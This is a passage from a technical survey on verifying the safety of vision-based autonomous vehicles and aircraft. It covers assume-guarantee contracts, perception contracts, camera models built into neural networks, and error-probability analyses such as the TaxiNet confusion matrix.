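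Abadi and Lamport argue that the extra step places no burden on an implementation, because a program could exploit a weaker rule only if it could predict that its environment was about to fail, or react to the failure in the same instant. The extra step is harder to provide in physical networks. Kanno and colleagues point out that designers need controllers that maintain their guarantees for one more step, and that methods for building them exist only for restricted kinds of specification.

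Rushby's team used PVS, a theorem prover, to check a rule of this kind by the computer scientist Ken McMillan. Their first proofs were long and difficult, but the final one was a short induction. The rule is sound but incomplete, meaning that some correct systems cannot be proved with it. Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that this limitation is unavoidable for circular rules that are also compositional. A proof may therefore fail because of the rule, even when the system is correct.

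If the modules cannot provide the extra step, the designers can remove the circle. Kanno and his co-authors represent a network as a graph, with an arrow from one module to another if the first is able to violate what the second assumes about it. They prove that the local contracts imply the specification of the whole network if and only if each module's specification satisfies its neighbours' assumptions and the arrows form no cycle. Designers can delete an arrow by weakening an assumption until the neighbour is physically unable to violate it, but this forces the controllers to be more cautious. They can also merge the modules in a cycle into one, but computing the controller for the merged module requires more computation.

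### Tools for checking and computing contracts

Engineers rarely do these proofs by hand. Most of the tools check a decomposition that engineers have already written, while Pacti computes new contracts.

| Tool | What engineers supply | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| AGREE | An architecture model with a contract for each component | Checks that the component contracts imply the system's contract |
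| OCRA | Contracts in temporal logic for a system and its parts | Checks that the parts' contracts together refine the system's contract |
| FRET | Requirements in restricted English | Translates them into temporal logic |
| CoCoSim with Kind 2 | A Simulink model of the design, with contracts attached | Checks that the model satisfies its contracts at every step |
| KeYmaera X | A control program combined with differential equations for the motion | Helps to build a machine-checked proof about the continuous motion |
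| Pacti | Contracts for the known parts | Computes the contract of the composed system, or of a missing part |

KeYmaera X is best suited to the physics of the brake, where speed and distance change continuously between readings. The other tools work better for the control logic, such as which mode the controller is in.

The kinds of formula a tool accepts also limit what it can prove. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes a version of Pacti that accepted only linear inequalities. These are enough for the brake at a fixed speed of 20 m/s, where every term is a number of metres, but they cannot express the term v²/2a when the speed varies.

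Pacti could not handle contracts about time until 2026, when Narter and colleagues extended it to GR(1), the restricted temporal logic in which they specified their emergency brake. The hard part is removing internal variables. For example, a contract for the whole brake should not mention the speed command that the supervisor sends to the vehicle, since that command is not visible from outside. Pacti has to find an assumption that suffices whatever the command is, and a guarantee that holds for every command the modules could exchange. If GR(1) cannot express the exact answer, Pacti uses a safe approximation, with an assumption that may be stricter than necessary and a guarantee that may be weaker than the exact one.

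Composing the supervisor with the vehicle produced a condition that neither contract contains. If there is no warning, the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away. At shorter distances the supervisor may command less than 2 m/s, but the vehicle needs at least 2 m/s in its "moving" mode. Under the contracts, no obstacle beyond 15 metres triggers a warning. Together, these conditions rule out any obstacle between 15 and 20 metres away, but a car approaching a parked lorry would normally pass through that range. The designers would presumably have to change one of the two contracts before anyone could use the brake.

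Pacti computed the composition and the quotient for this example in about a second, but larger problems can take much longer. In synthetic tests with true-or-false variables, it took 0.06 seconds to remove two variables from an assumption-type condition and 27 seconds to remove six, and it had not finished removing eight after 10 minutes. With numerical variables, it removed up to eight in less than 0.8 seconds.

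### An inspection rover and two aircraft

Compositional verification has had the most success on conventional software. In a 2021 case study, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and several universities applied FRET, CoCoSim and Kind 2 to the design of an inspection rover. The rover has to explore an area and visit hot spots without hitting obstacles or running out of battery. The team wrote the requirements in FRET, attached the resulting contracts to components in a Simulink model, and used Kind 2 to check the decomposition. They modelled part of the navigation separately in Event-B, which develops a design through a series of proved refinements. The results apply to a real rover only if each component meets its contract.

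DARPA, the US defence research agency, applied the approach to real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017 and focused on hacking rather than collisions. The teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They wrote contracts for the components and used AGREE to check properties of the whole architecture.

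Such a proof assumes that components can affect each other only through the interfaces in the model. Malicious code could break that assumption by overwriting another component's memory. The teams therefore ran the software on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it keeps programs apart. The seL4 developers spent roughly 20 person-years verifying about 8,700 lines of C, although other projects can reuse the result.

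DARPA also hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the aircraft. They had broken into the original quadcopter, but they found no way into the rebuilt one, even with its source code. On Little Bird they started with control of a section of the onboard computer that ran unverified camera software, and they could not get from there to the flight controls. This is strong test evidence, though a different team might have found a weakness. It also concerns only the separation between components. The kernel stops a compromised camera program from taking over the flight controls, but it does not make the program's distance estimates correct.

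## Working out how accurate perception has to be

The braking calculation started from a known perception error of 2 metres and ended with a threshold for the controller. Nobody knows in advance how large a trained network's errors will be, so researchers instead analyse the controller and the vehicle without the network and compute which perception errors the closed loop can tolerate. This gives a requirement on the network. In contract terms, the requirement is the quotient, with perception as the missing module.

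To work out how accurate perception has to be, researchers usually treat the camera and the network as one module. Hsieh (2023) explains in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* that separating them would require engineers to specify the right response to every possible image. The combined module takes the car's true position as input and outputs a reported position, so the error is the difference between the two.

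### Keeping a car in its lane

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the right. The car is safe while x lies between −1 and 1. Perception reports x + e, where e is the error, and at each step the controller steers back by half the reported distance:

x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5(x − e)

With perfect perception, the distance from the centre halves at every step. With an error, the car stays within 1 metre of the centre exactly when x − e lies between −2 and 2, which means

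x − 2 ≤ e ≤ x + 2

At the lane centre, an error of up to 2 metres either way is harmless. At the right edge, where x = 1, the error can be anywhere from −1 to +3 metres. An error of −1 makes the car appear to be in the centre, so the controller does nothing and the car stays at the edge. An error below −1 would make the controller steer further right. An error of +3 makes the car appear to be at x = 4, so the controller moves it 2 metres left, to the opposite edge.

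A single error bound for the whole lane would have to be 1 metre, because that is the most the car can tolerate in the dangerous direction at either edge. This bound would reject a network that errs by 1.5 metres in mid-lane, where such errors are harmless. A contract that varies with the car's position accepts this network, provided its errors are smaller near the edges.

If every error is in the permitted range, a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is still within 1 metre of it after one step, and so after any number of steps. The positions from −1 to 1 form an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.

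A network that always reports "centre" also meets this requirement, because the controller then never steers and nothing else in this model moves the car sideways. If wind can push the car by up to 0.2 metres per step, the permitted range narrows to x − 1.6 ≤ e ≤ x + 1.6. At the right edge the error must then be at least −0.6, and this network fails because its error there is −1. Engineers derive the requirement on perception from the model of the car, so an inaccurate model can make the requirement too weak.

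### Generating the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this kind of calculation in their 2023 paper. They model the controller and the vehicle as transition systems, which consist of a finite number of states and labelled steps between them. Perception may report anything at any time, however wrong. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Add an error state to the model, and direct every violation of the safety property to it.
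2. Hide all steps that do not cross the interface with perception. Only the reports remain visible, with or without the true states of the vehicle.
3. After hiding, the same visible sequence may lead to several states. Track these as a set, and treat the whole set as an error if it contains the error state.
4. Send any sequence that the controller and vehicle can never produce to an extra state in which everything is permitted, since there is no reason to restrict it.
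5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

What is left describes all the sequences of reports that keep the system safe. It is the weakest assumption for the chosen interface, meaning that a perception module makes the system safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption. A stricter requirement would reject some safe modules.

The case study is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera picture, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to the line. The aircraft has to stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The coarsest model divides each quantity into three bands. The central position band extends 2.7 metres to each side of the line, and "straight" covers headings within about 12 degrees. The network's estimates therefore fall into nine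 possible combinations, and the controller maps each one to "go straight", "turn left" or "turn right".

The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. From there it can safely reach seven combinations of position and heading, and the generated assumption implies a rule for each:

| True position | True heading | Safe commands | Acceptable reports, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | Any | 9 |
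| Centre | Left | Straight, right | 6 |
| Centre | Right | Straight, left | 6 |
| Left | Straight | Straight, right | 6 |
| Right | Straight | Straight, left | 6 |
| Left | Left | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | Left | 3 |

As in the lane, any report will do when the aircraft is in the middle, but an aircraft that is already off to one side and heading outwards needs a report that turns it back. Păsăreanu and colleagues call these rules local specifications and prove that the system is safe if the module always obeys them. Developers can check the rules one image at a time, given the true state for each image.

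The rules are also much more lenient than the usual accuracy test. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images to measure how often it confuses the bands. The rates they give for one version of the network imply that, when the aircraft is on the left and heading left, both parts of the report are correct in only 31% of cases, but the report is acceptable in 97%. This calculation assumes, as their model does, that errors in position and heading are independent. When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, 31% of the reports are again fully correct, but only 74% are acceptable. This version of the network would thus give a dangerous report about a quarter of the time in one of the two states that allow no wrong command, which an average accuracy score would not show.

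The assumptions were small compared with the models they came from. In the coarse model, the assumption has 7 states, and the controller and aircraft together have 99. With 101 position bands, which give 303 possible reports, the assumption has 301 states, and the controller and aircraft together have 92,709. The computation took 82 seconds with 101 bands and 3 seconds with half as many, so much finer grids would probably need a better algorithm.

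The true state of an aircraft in service is not available, so the team also generated an assumption about the reports alone, for use as a runtime monitor. Leaving out the true states can only make the assumption stricter, and for some systems it would rule out every sequence of reports. For TaxiNet the assumption again has seven states, one for each row of the table. The model of the aircraft is deterministic, so the reports determine the commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes. The monitor therefore tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning from a known starting point. If a gust of wind or a slippery surface moved the real aircraft differently, the tracked position would be wrong and the monitor's guarantee would no longer hold.

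### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption depends only on the controller and the vehicle, so generating it requires no data from the network. Sayan Mitra's group at Illinois developed an approach that uses both the safety requirement and the network's recorded behaviour. The first version, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), uses data to learn where the network's estimates tend to fall for each true position. It then analyses the control program to choose the size and shape of a region around those estimates, so that the system stays safe as long as the estimates fall inside the region.

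Such a region is a perception contract. Formally, it is a function M that assigns a set of permitted reports M(x) to every true state x. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state x under consideration and every environment e in a declared range, the actual report o(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the closed loop stays safe even if perception may return any value in M(x) at each step.

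If both conditions hold, the real system is safe. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. Any network conforms to a contract that permits every report, but such a contract can't be used to prove safety. A contract that permits only perfect reports is correct, but no real network conforms to it. The task is to find a contract that permits the reports the network actually produces and excludes those that would make the car unsafe. In the lane example, the largest correct contract permits every report from 2x − 2 to 2x + 2.

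The definition requires conformance in every state the system can reach, but the purpose of the contract is to show which states those are. Li and colleagues point out that one can avoid this apparent circularity by starting with a very crude estimate of the reachable states, and that the contract can then prove a much stronger requirement.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, write contracts as logical formulas. They first use an invariant set to prove that the system would be safe with perfect perception. A report is acceptable if the controller's response to it keeps the system inside that set. A learning program proposes a formula that covers the network's reports on a finite set of images. A verifier then either accepts the formula or returns a counterexample, which the program uses to propose another. They tested the method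 on a lane-tracking electric vehicle and on a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

They also argue that checking a network against its contract reveals more than watching the car. A car on a dry road may stay in its lane despite a poor estimate. The contract also covers other speeds and wet surfaces, so checking the same estimate against it can reveal the problem before the car meets those conditions.

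### Finding the environments in which a system is safe

Sometimes no contract satisfies both conditions, because perception works badly in some of the declared environments. Li and colleagues' DaRePC algorithm searches for a smaller range of environments in which such a contract exists.

It starts by learning a contract from data. Each set M(x) is a ball, whose centre and radius depend on the state. The algorithm draws states and environments at random, runs the actual perception code on them, and fits the centre to the reports by ordinary regression. It then fits the radius by quantile regression, which finds a curve that a chosen fraction of the data lies below. The number of samples needed is

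n = −ln δ / 2ε²

where ε is the tolerated gap between the measured and true share of conforming reports, and δ is the accepted risk that the gap is larger. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, this gives about 34,500 samples. Strictly, the formula applies to a contract chosen before anyone draws the samples, whereas DaRePC fits the contract to them, so the resulting figure for conformance needs an independent check.

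The algorithm next computes all the states that the system could reach if perception returned any value the contract permits. If those states always satisfy the safety requirement, it returns the contract and the range of environments. If at some moment all of them violate the requirement, it returns a counterexample. If only some violate it, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes environments that are far from normal conditions, learns a new contract and repeats the check. The researchers prove that this process ends with one of these two results under some assumptions, mainly that the learned contracts converge to the network's actual behaviour as the range of environments shrinks.

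Their first case study is a system that lands an aircraft by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it descends from about 120 metres above the ground. The researchers varied the ambient brightness from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1 is normal, and the angle of the sun to the runway from about −6 to 34 degrees.

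After 12 rounds, DaRePC had ruled out most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also ruled out a region of nearly normal light with the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees. The researchers found that glare there made the runway too bright for the network to detect the points. At the same sun angles, the system was safe in dimmer ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the missing brightness. Setting only a minimum and a maximum brightness would have misclassified both of these regions.

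All 30 simulated landings in the remaining environments met the requirement. Of 10 landings in the removed environments, 8 violated it and 2 met it, so the algorithm had also removed some safe conditions. When the researchers widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 metres to 100–140 metres, DaRePC returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed.

The proof requires every report to be inside the contract, but Li and colleagues aimed for 90% conformance and measured 92.4%. The 30 simulated landings are a useful independent check and gave a better result, with 29,590 of about 30,000 reports inside the contract. That still leaves an average of about 14 reports per landing outside it. One landing left the set of states that the algorithm had computed as reachable, although it stayed within the safety requirement. The evidence that these landings were safe therefore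 comes more from the simulations and the margin in the requirement than from the theorem.

In the second study, a drone had to fly through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the team's laboratory, with varying fog and darkness. Its position estimates were so sensitive to these conditions that the researchers lowered the conformance target to 70%. After 23 rounds, DaRePC had ruled out all conditions except a small region around clear air and full light. All 20 simulated flights inside this region were safe, and 19 of 20 flights outside it violated the requirement. The final contract covered 72.4% of the sampled reports.

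Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extended the method from safety to stability. Their contracts ensure that the aircraft converges to within 3.6 metres of its planned approach. They applied the method to simulated images and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. For both sets of images, they found a range of conditions in which the contract establishes stability.

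### From a report back to the true value

A controller cannot look up M(x) during operation because it receives only a reported value, not the true state x. An inverse perception contract therefore maps the reported value to a set that should contain the true value.

In the lane example without wind, suppose perception reports that the car is 1.5 metres right of centre. Under the largest correct contract, the car could be anywhere from 0.25 metres left of centre to 1 metre right. The original controller steers 0.75 metres left, which is safe but could take the car to the left edge. A controller designed to use this range can steer 0.375 metres left, the range's midpoint, and keep the car within 0.625 metres of the centre.

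*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) builds such a contract for a real quadcopter. The quadcopter had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres at the pad. A small neural network takes in the quadcopter's state and the reported position of the pad, and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the pad and also large ones, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would never miss but would be useless for landing.

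The controller lands the quadcopter only if the ellipsoid is small enough to fit into the target box. The quadcopter then flies to a point above the ellipsoid's centre, level with its top, and switches off its motors. If the ellipsoid is too large, the quadcopter flies towards its centre but stops at its surface, since the pad could be anywhere inside. It then takes another measurement.

With this controller, the quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials. When the researchers replaced the learned ellipsoid with a tiny one around each measurement, so that the controller treated the measurement as almost exact, 9 of 10 landings failed. The method does not guarantee that the quadcopter will ever land, because a new measurement may be no more accurate than the last.

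### The objection to learning from samples

A contract fitted to samples describes how the network behaved on those samples. The network may violate it on the next image, and then the proof of safety no longer applies. Păsăreanu and colleagues raise this objection to the first version of Mitra's method, arguing that it cannot give strong guarantees about the system because it only measures how close the real network is to its abstraction. With quantile regression, the contract doesn't cover even all the samples it was fitted to, since the method deliberately leaves a fraction of them out.

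Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove conformance for a module that works from images, but they argue that the contract separates this problem from everything else. Engineers can prove correctness with established tools, then test conformance with images from the field and synthetic images of rare situations. The contract also defines exactly what counts as a failure, a definition testers would otherwise lack. Hsieh describes the approach as a compromise in which engineers prove that the system with the abstraction is safe and estimate statistically how well the abstraction fits the real module.

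This answer is reasonable, and the weakest-assumption method needs a similar one. Its derivation uses no samples, but the unproved step is again the one involving images.

The statistical estimate also holds only for conditions like those in which the team collected the data, a limitation of DaRePC that Li and colleagues acknowledge. In the quadcopter tests, a small change was enough to make the estimate unreliable. Most of the perception error came from a time lag between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position. With the camera buffer size used in training, the pad's true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. Increasing the buffer size from 1 to 5, which made the images older, raised this to 11.05%. A software update could change the buffer size even if the perception network stayed the same.

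Nonconformance can also cause accidents directly. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used an inverse contract to correct a simulated car's perception while it drove, and prevented 33 of 45 failures. They traced the other 12 to the true state lying outside the set that the contract gave, a problem they acknowledge any data-based method would face.

More recent work treats the fit between contract and network as a separate problem. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes three tasks: building the abstraction from samples, proving safety with it, and validating the guarantee on data from the deployment environment. Even methods that design the controller around perception errors depend on this fit. *VISION-SLS* (2026), which plans routes through regions where perception is accurate,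 achieved 100% safety on a small-scale racing car problem, compared with 93% for an earlier method, but its safety guarantee holds only if the learned bound on the perception error is valid.

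## Proving perception correct with a model of the camera

Perception contracts still rely on sampling for one step, checking that the network's reports stay inside the contract in every state. To prove this, engineers have to know which images the network could receive in each state. Network verifiers compute bounds on a network's outputs for a set of inputs, but engineers must supply that set. Specifying it is easy when the inputs are a position and a speed, which need only a range each, but much harder when they are images of a runway, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

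A camera model supplies the set indirectly. It is a function g that takes the vehicle's state s, and perhaps conditions z such as the height of the sun, and returns an image. Engineers feed its output into the perception network h. The combined function h(g(s, z)) takes and returns only a few numbers, so the verifier can again work with ranges.

### Why robustness to small pixel changes is not enough

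Many proofs about vision networks concern robustness. The verifier takes one image, lets every pixel change by a small amount, and proves that the output hardly changes. Katz and colleagues object that these proofs cover noise but not changes such as different lighting or skid marks on the runway.

It also misses the vehicle's own movement. In a simple pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 400, a runway edge 20 metres to the side and 400 metres ahead appears 20 pixels from the centre. When the aircraft is 20 metres closer, the edge appears about 21 pixels from the centre. In a black-and-white image, this shift turns some pixels from black to white, the largest change possible. A robustness proof that let every pixel change this much would have to cover every possible image,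 including pure noise, but one that allowed only smaller changes would not cover what the aircraft sees 20 metres further on.

### Deriving the image from the scene

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) built the pinhole formula into a neural network that needs no training. Their aircraft approaches a runway that consists of two lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. The camera produces a 16 × 16 image in which each pixel is either on or off.

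The division in the formula is a problem. The verifier accepts networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and these networks cannot divide exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image. In these coordinates, whether the line crosses one side of a pixel depends only on the signs of four linear expressions, which ReLU units can test exactly. The pixel is on if the line crosses any of its four sides. This takes 68 units per pixel for each line, or about 34,800 units for an image with both lines.

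They then verify the landing in three steps:

1. Divide the new coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cubes and use the aircraft's equations of motion to work out which cubes it can move to from each one.
2. Find how far the control command may vary within a cube before the aircraft could reach an unsafe region.
3. Use a network verifier to check that the camera model and the controller together stay within this limit in every cube.

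The second step took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each limit they tried. The third took an average of 76 seconds per cube, so all 4,096 would take about 86 hours. They report that the controller, a network with two layers of 128 units, is safe. The second step checks 20 time steps of 0.1 seconds each, or two seconds of flight. The camera model doesn't include noise, and the computation required grows with the number of pixels.

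Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, moved to images of 640 × 480 pixels, 1,200 times as many pixels as before. Their camera model draws any flat object made of polygons by projecting the corners into the image and testing whether each pixel lies inside a polygon. They applied it to a road sign that warns of slow vehicles and to runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 centimetres. For each target, they trained a network with four convolutional layers to estimate the camera's pose (its position and orientation relative to the target).

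The property they set out to prove is a bound on the error of that estimate. No vehicle moves in the proof, but a proof about braking or landing could use such a bound as its perception guarantee. They generate an image for every pose on a grid, measure the network's error on each, and calculate how much larger the error could be between grid points:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L_c L_n + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L_c limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L_n limits how fast the network's estimate changes with the image. δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. The researchers set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid produced the same image. For the road sign, the bound on the position error is 50 × (1 × 0.165 + 1) + 375 = 434 millimetres. The grid has 1.58 million poses, and at the reported speed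 the camera model would take about an hour and a half to draw them one at a time. The grid for the runway markings has 5.83 million poses, which would take about 50 hours.

The bounds for the runway markings, 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees, are too loose to be useful. The camera is between 1.2 and 4 metres away and at most 0.6 metres off-centre in each direction. A program that ignored the image and always returned the middle of this region would be wrong by at most about 1,640 millimetres in a straight line and 20 degrees. The network's median error is far smaller, at 128 millimetres, but its worst error on the grid is 1,963 millimetres, and the bound has to exceed that. The sign's bounds, 434 millimetres and 21.8 degrees, improve on a fixed answer.

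The derivation also has a gap, because it assumes that the image changes at a limited rate as the camera moves, but a pixel that is either on or off switches all at once. Taken literally, a limited rate would mean that a small enough movement never changes the image, and therefore that no movement does. A looser condition, on how much the image can change over a whole grid step, would repair the proof. Santa Cruz and colleagues instead use the value 1 for L_c. They also report that the errors at 500,000 further test poses were all within the bound, but they drew these poses from the same grid, so the test does not cover poses between grid points.

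The researchers compared the camera model with images of the sign from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel. After they converted its output to black and white, the sign's corners were within about 3 pixels of their positions in the model. The bound can allow for such differences. If up to n pixels are wrong, in any arrangement, it grows by L_n√n, so 400 wrong pixels would add about 3 millimetres for the sign. They note that a large object in front of the target, or a change of lighting across the whole image, would exceed such an allowance.

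### Learning the camera from images

A geometric model of the camera works when engineers can describe the shape of everything that matters in the scene. Katz and colleagues wanted to verify an aircraft taxiing down a runway with worn markings and a dashed centre line, so they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce the images. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from the training images. Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two random numbers. These random numbers, called latents, represent everything else that changes the view, such as which part of a dash is visible.

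The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into a grid of 128 × 128 cells, and a verifier bounded the steering commands that the generator and perception network together could produce in each cell. The researchers then used these bounds and the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach. They proved that, for all images the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre line within a few seconds.

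The proof needed heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes how colour images of 200 × 360 pixels were reduced to grey images of 8 × 16, and how the GAN was replaced by a smaller network that imitates it. The range of the latents is also somewhat arbitrary. Katz and colleagues trained with values between −1 and 1, but the published benchmark uses only −0.8 to 0.8. This leaves out 36% of the combinations of latent values, and nobody can say which runway conditions they represent.

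Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle. To get tighter bounds, they joined the generator, the networks and the car's motion into one large network and analysed several time steps at once.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that latents harm verification because they have no physical meaning. Engineers therefore have to choose wide ranges for them, and the verifier has to cover many images that the camera would never take. The paper's deterministic world model has no latents and generates exactly one image for each state.

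The training gives more weight to errors in the parts of the image that most affect the controller. To find these parts, the researchers cover one patch of an image at a time and measure how much the controller's command changes. The training also penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the generated image and for the original.

The researchers tested the method on a braking car in the CARLA driving simulator and on three standard control problems, using greyscale images of, for example, 96 × 96 pixels. The braking car must never collide and must stop within a set distance of the vehicle ahead. The model matched the simulated camera better than a GAN did, and its bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. In the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the verifier classified about 92% of the starting states as safe or unsafe within a fixed time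 limit. The undecided share fell from 21.9% to 8.2% when the researchers split cells where this most affected the controller's commands, instead of halving them in every dimension.

A model that produces one image per state cannot represent the same road at both noon and dusk. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore reintroduces latents, but ties them to measurable conditions. For the braking car, the latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent changes its brightness and contrast. Because the latent is a physical quantity, engineers can tell which conditions a proof over its whole range covers.

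Their car starts up to 60 metres from an obstacle, moving at up to 30 metres per second, and has to stop before reaching it. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and first simulated thousands of runs in each to look for a collision. If they found none, they computed bounds on the states the car could reach, split the cell where those bounds were too loose, and worked backwards from a collision.

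| Camera model | Verified by | GPU-hours | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The large number of unsafe cells is mostly due to the car's braking limit. Under full braking it decelerates at about 7.9 m/s², so no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting states. Almost all of the undecided cells in the last row had not yet been analysed. The researchers estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

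The only complete result is for the grey GAN, the less realistic of the two camera models. Akinwande and colleagues compared images from each model with 2,487 simulated images held out of the world model's training. On a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the grey GAN scored 0.45 and the colour world model 0.82. The average pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.186 for the grey GAN and 0.118 for the world model.

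The colour result also concerns a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. The original network uses attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of the image to each other and is hard to bound. It is more accurate than the replacement, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres against 0.38, but much harder to prove safe. In 10 GPU-hours, the researchers could verify 120 cells with the replacement but only 10 with the original.

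### From generated images to the real camera

Akinwande and colleagues say that their guarantees hold for the system with the generator in place of the camera, and that no formal guarantee relates the two. The proof covers every state s in a verified cell and every z in the chosen range. It would also apply to the real car if, in each of these states, the generator could produce every image that the camera could take.

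No generator reproduces every pixel exactly, but a weaker condition would be enough. Suppose a proof shows that the network's reported distance is within 1.5 metres of the truth for all generated images. Suppose also that for every real image, there is a generated image of the same state, and the network's reported distances for the two images differ by at most 0.5 metres. Then the error on real images is at most 2 metres, the bound assumed in the earlier braking example.

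The 0.5 metres has to hold for every image the camera could take, but a test on held-out images can only support it for images like those in the test. The unproved step has therefore moved from the perception network to the camera model. The proof still helps because it covers all the states between the tested ones. If the camera model does not depend on the perception network, developers can also reuse it after retraining that network. The world model of Akinwande and colleagues has this advantage. Geng and colleagues use the controller to train theirs, so a new controller would probably need a new camera model.

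The usual measures of fidelity are also poorly suited to this purpose. Suppose a distant car covers 2 × 2 pixels of a 32 × 32 image and the generator leaves it out, making each of those pixels wrong by 0.5. The average pixel error would rise only from 0.118 to 0.122, even though braking depends on detecting the car. Katz and colleagues check how well the generator covers the data by searching for the generated image closest to each training image, but they also measure closeness in pixels. Comparing the network's outputs for the real and generated images is more informative, and the largest difference matters more than the average.

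The number of test images can be misleading too. All 2,487 images came from simulation rather than a real camera. They were taken on 50 drives in one virtual town, and successive images from a drive are nearly the same, so they are closer to 50 tests than to 2,487 as evidence about new conditions.

Rain, glare and unfamiliar objects cause different problems for these models:

- **Rain.** Drops on the lens blur or displace parts of the image. The formal description of the braking problem lists weather among the conditions that affect the camera, but the world model's only latent is the height of the sun. The proof therefore does not cover wet roads or a wet lens.
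- **Glare.** Whether the sun dazzles a camera depends on its direction as well as its height. A generator without a latent for direction has to draw one image for both cases. If its training minimises the average squared pixel error, it will tend towards a blend of the two, which no camera would ever record. In a geometric model, glare across the image would use up the allowance for wrong pixels.
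- **Objects absent from training.** The state of the braking car consists of its speed and its distance to one obstacle. A pedestrian in front of that obstacle has no place in this description, so the generator never draws one. The proof could be entirely correct and the car could still hit her.

Engineers can add a latent variable for rain or the sun's direction, but they need training images that cover it, and the verifier has to consider a larger set of images in every cell. An object missing from the model is harder to add, because someone first has to think of it.

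Data from the place where the system will operate can reveal these omissions, but held-out images from the same simulator cannot. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses such data to calculate the probability that the new environment fits the model behind the safety proof. That model describes how often perception makes each error instead of generating images. If the road is wetter than the one modelled, this probability should fall, and confidence in the safety claim falls with it.

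## Estimating the chance of failure when perception errs

When a network sometimes breaks its perception contract, a worst-case proof no longer applies, but engineers can still estimate how likely the closed loop is to fail. They replace the camera and network with a table of error probabilities and connect the table to models of the controller and the vehicle.

### From a table of errors to a probability of failure

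Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, the taxiing network for which the same group generated safety assumptions. They divided the aircraft's distance from the centre line into five bands of 3.2 metres and its heading into three bands of about 23 degrees. Then they ran the network on the same 11,108 images and counted how often it reported each band. Such a count is called a confusion matrix. For the heading, it gives these rates:

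| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The table's size depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network. Developers usually compute confusion matrices anyway.

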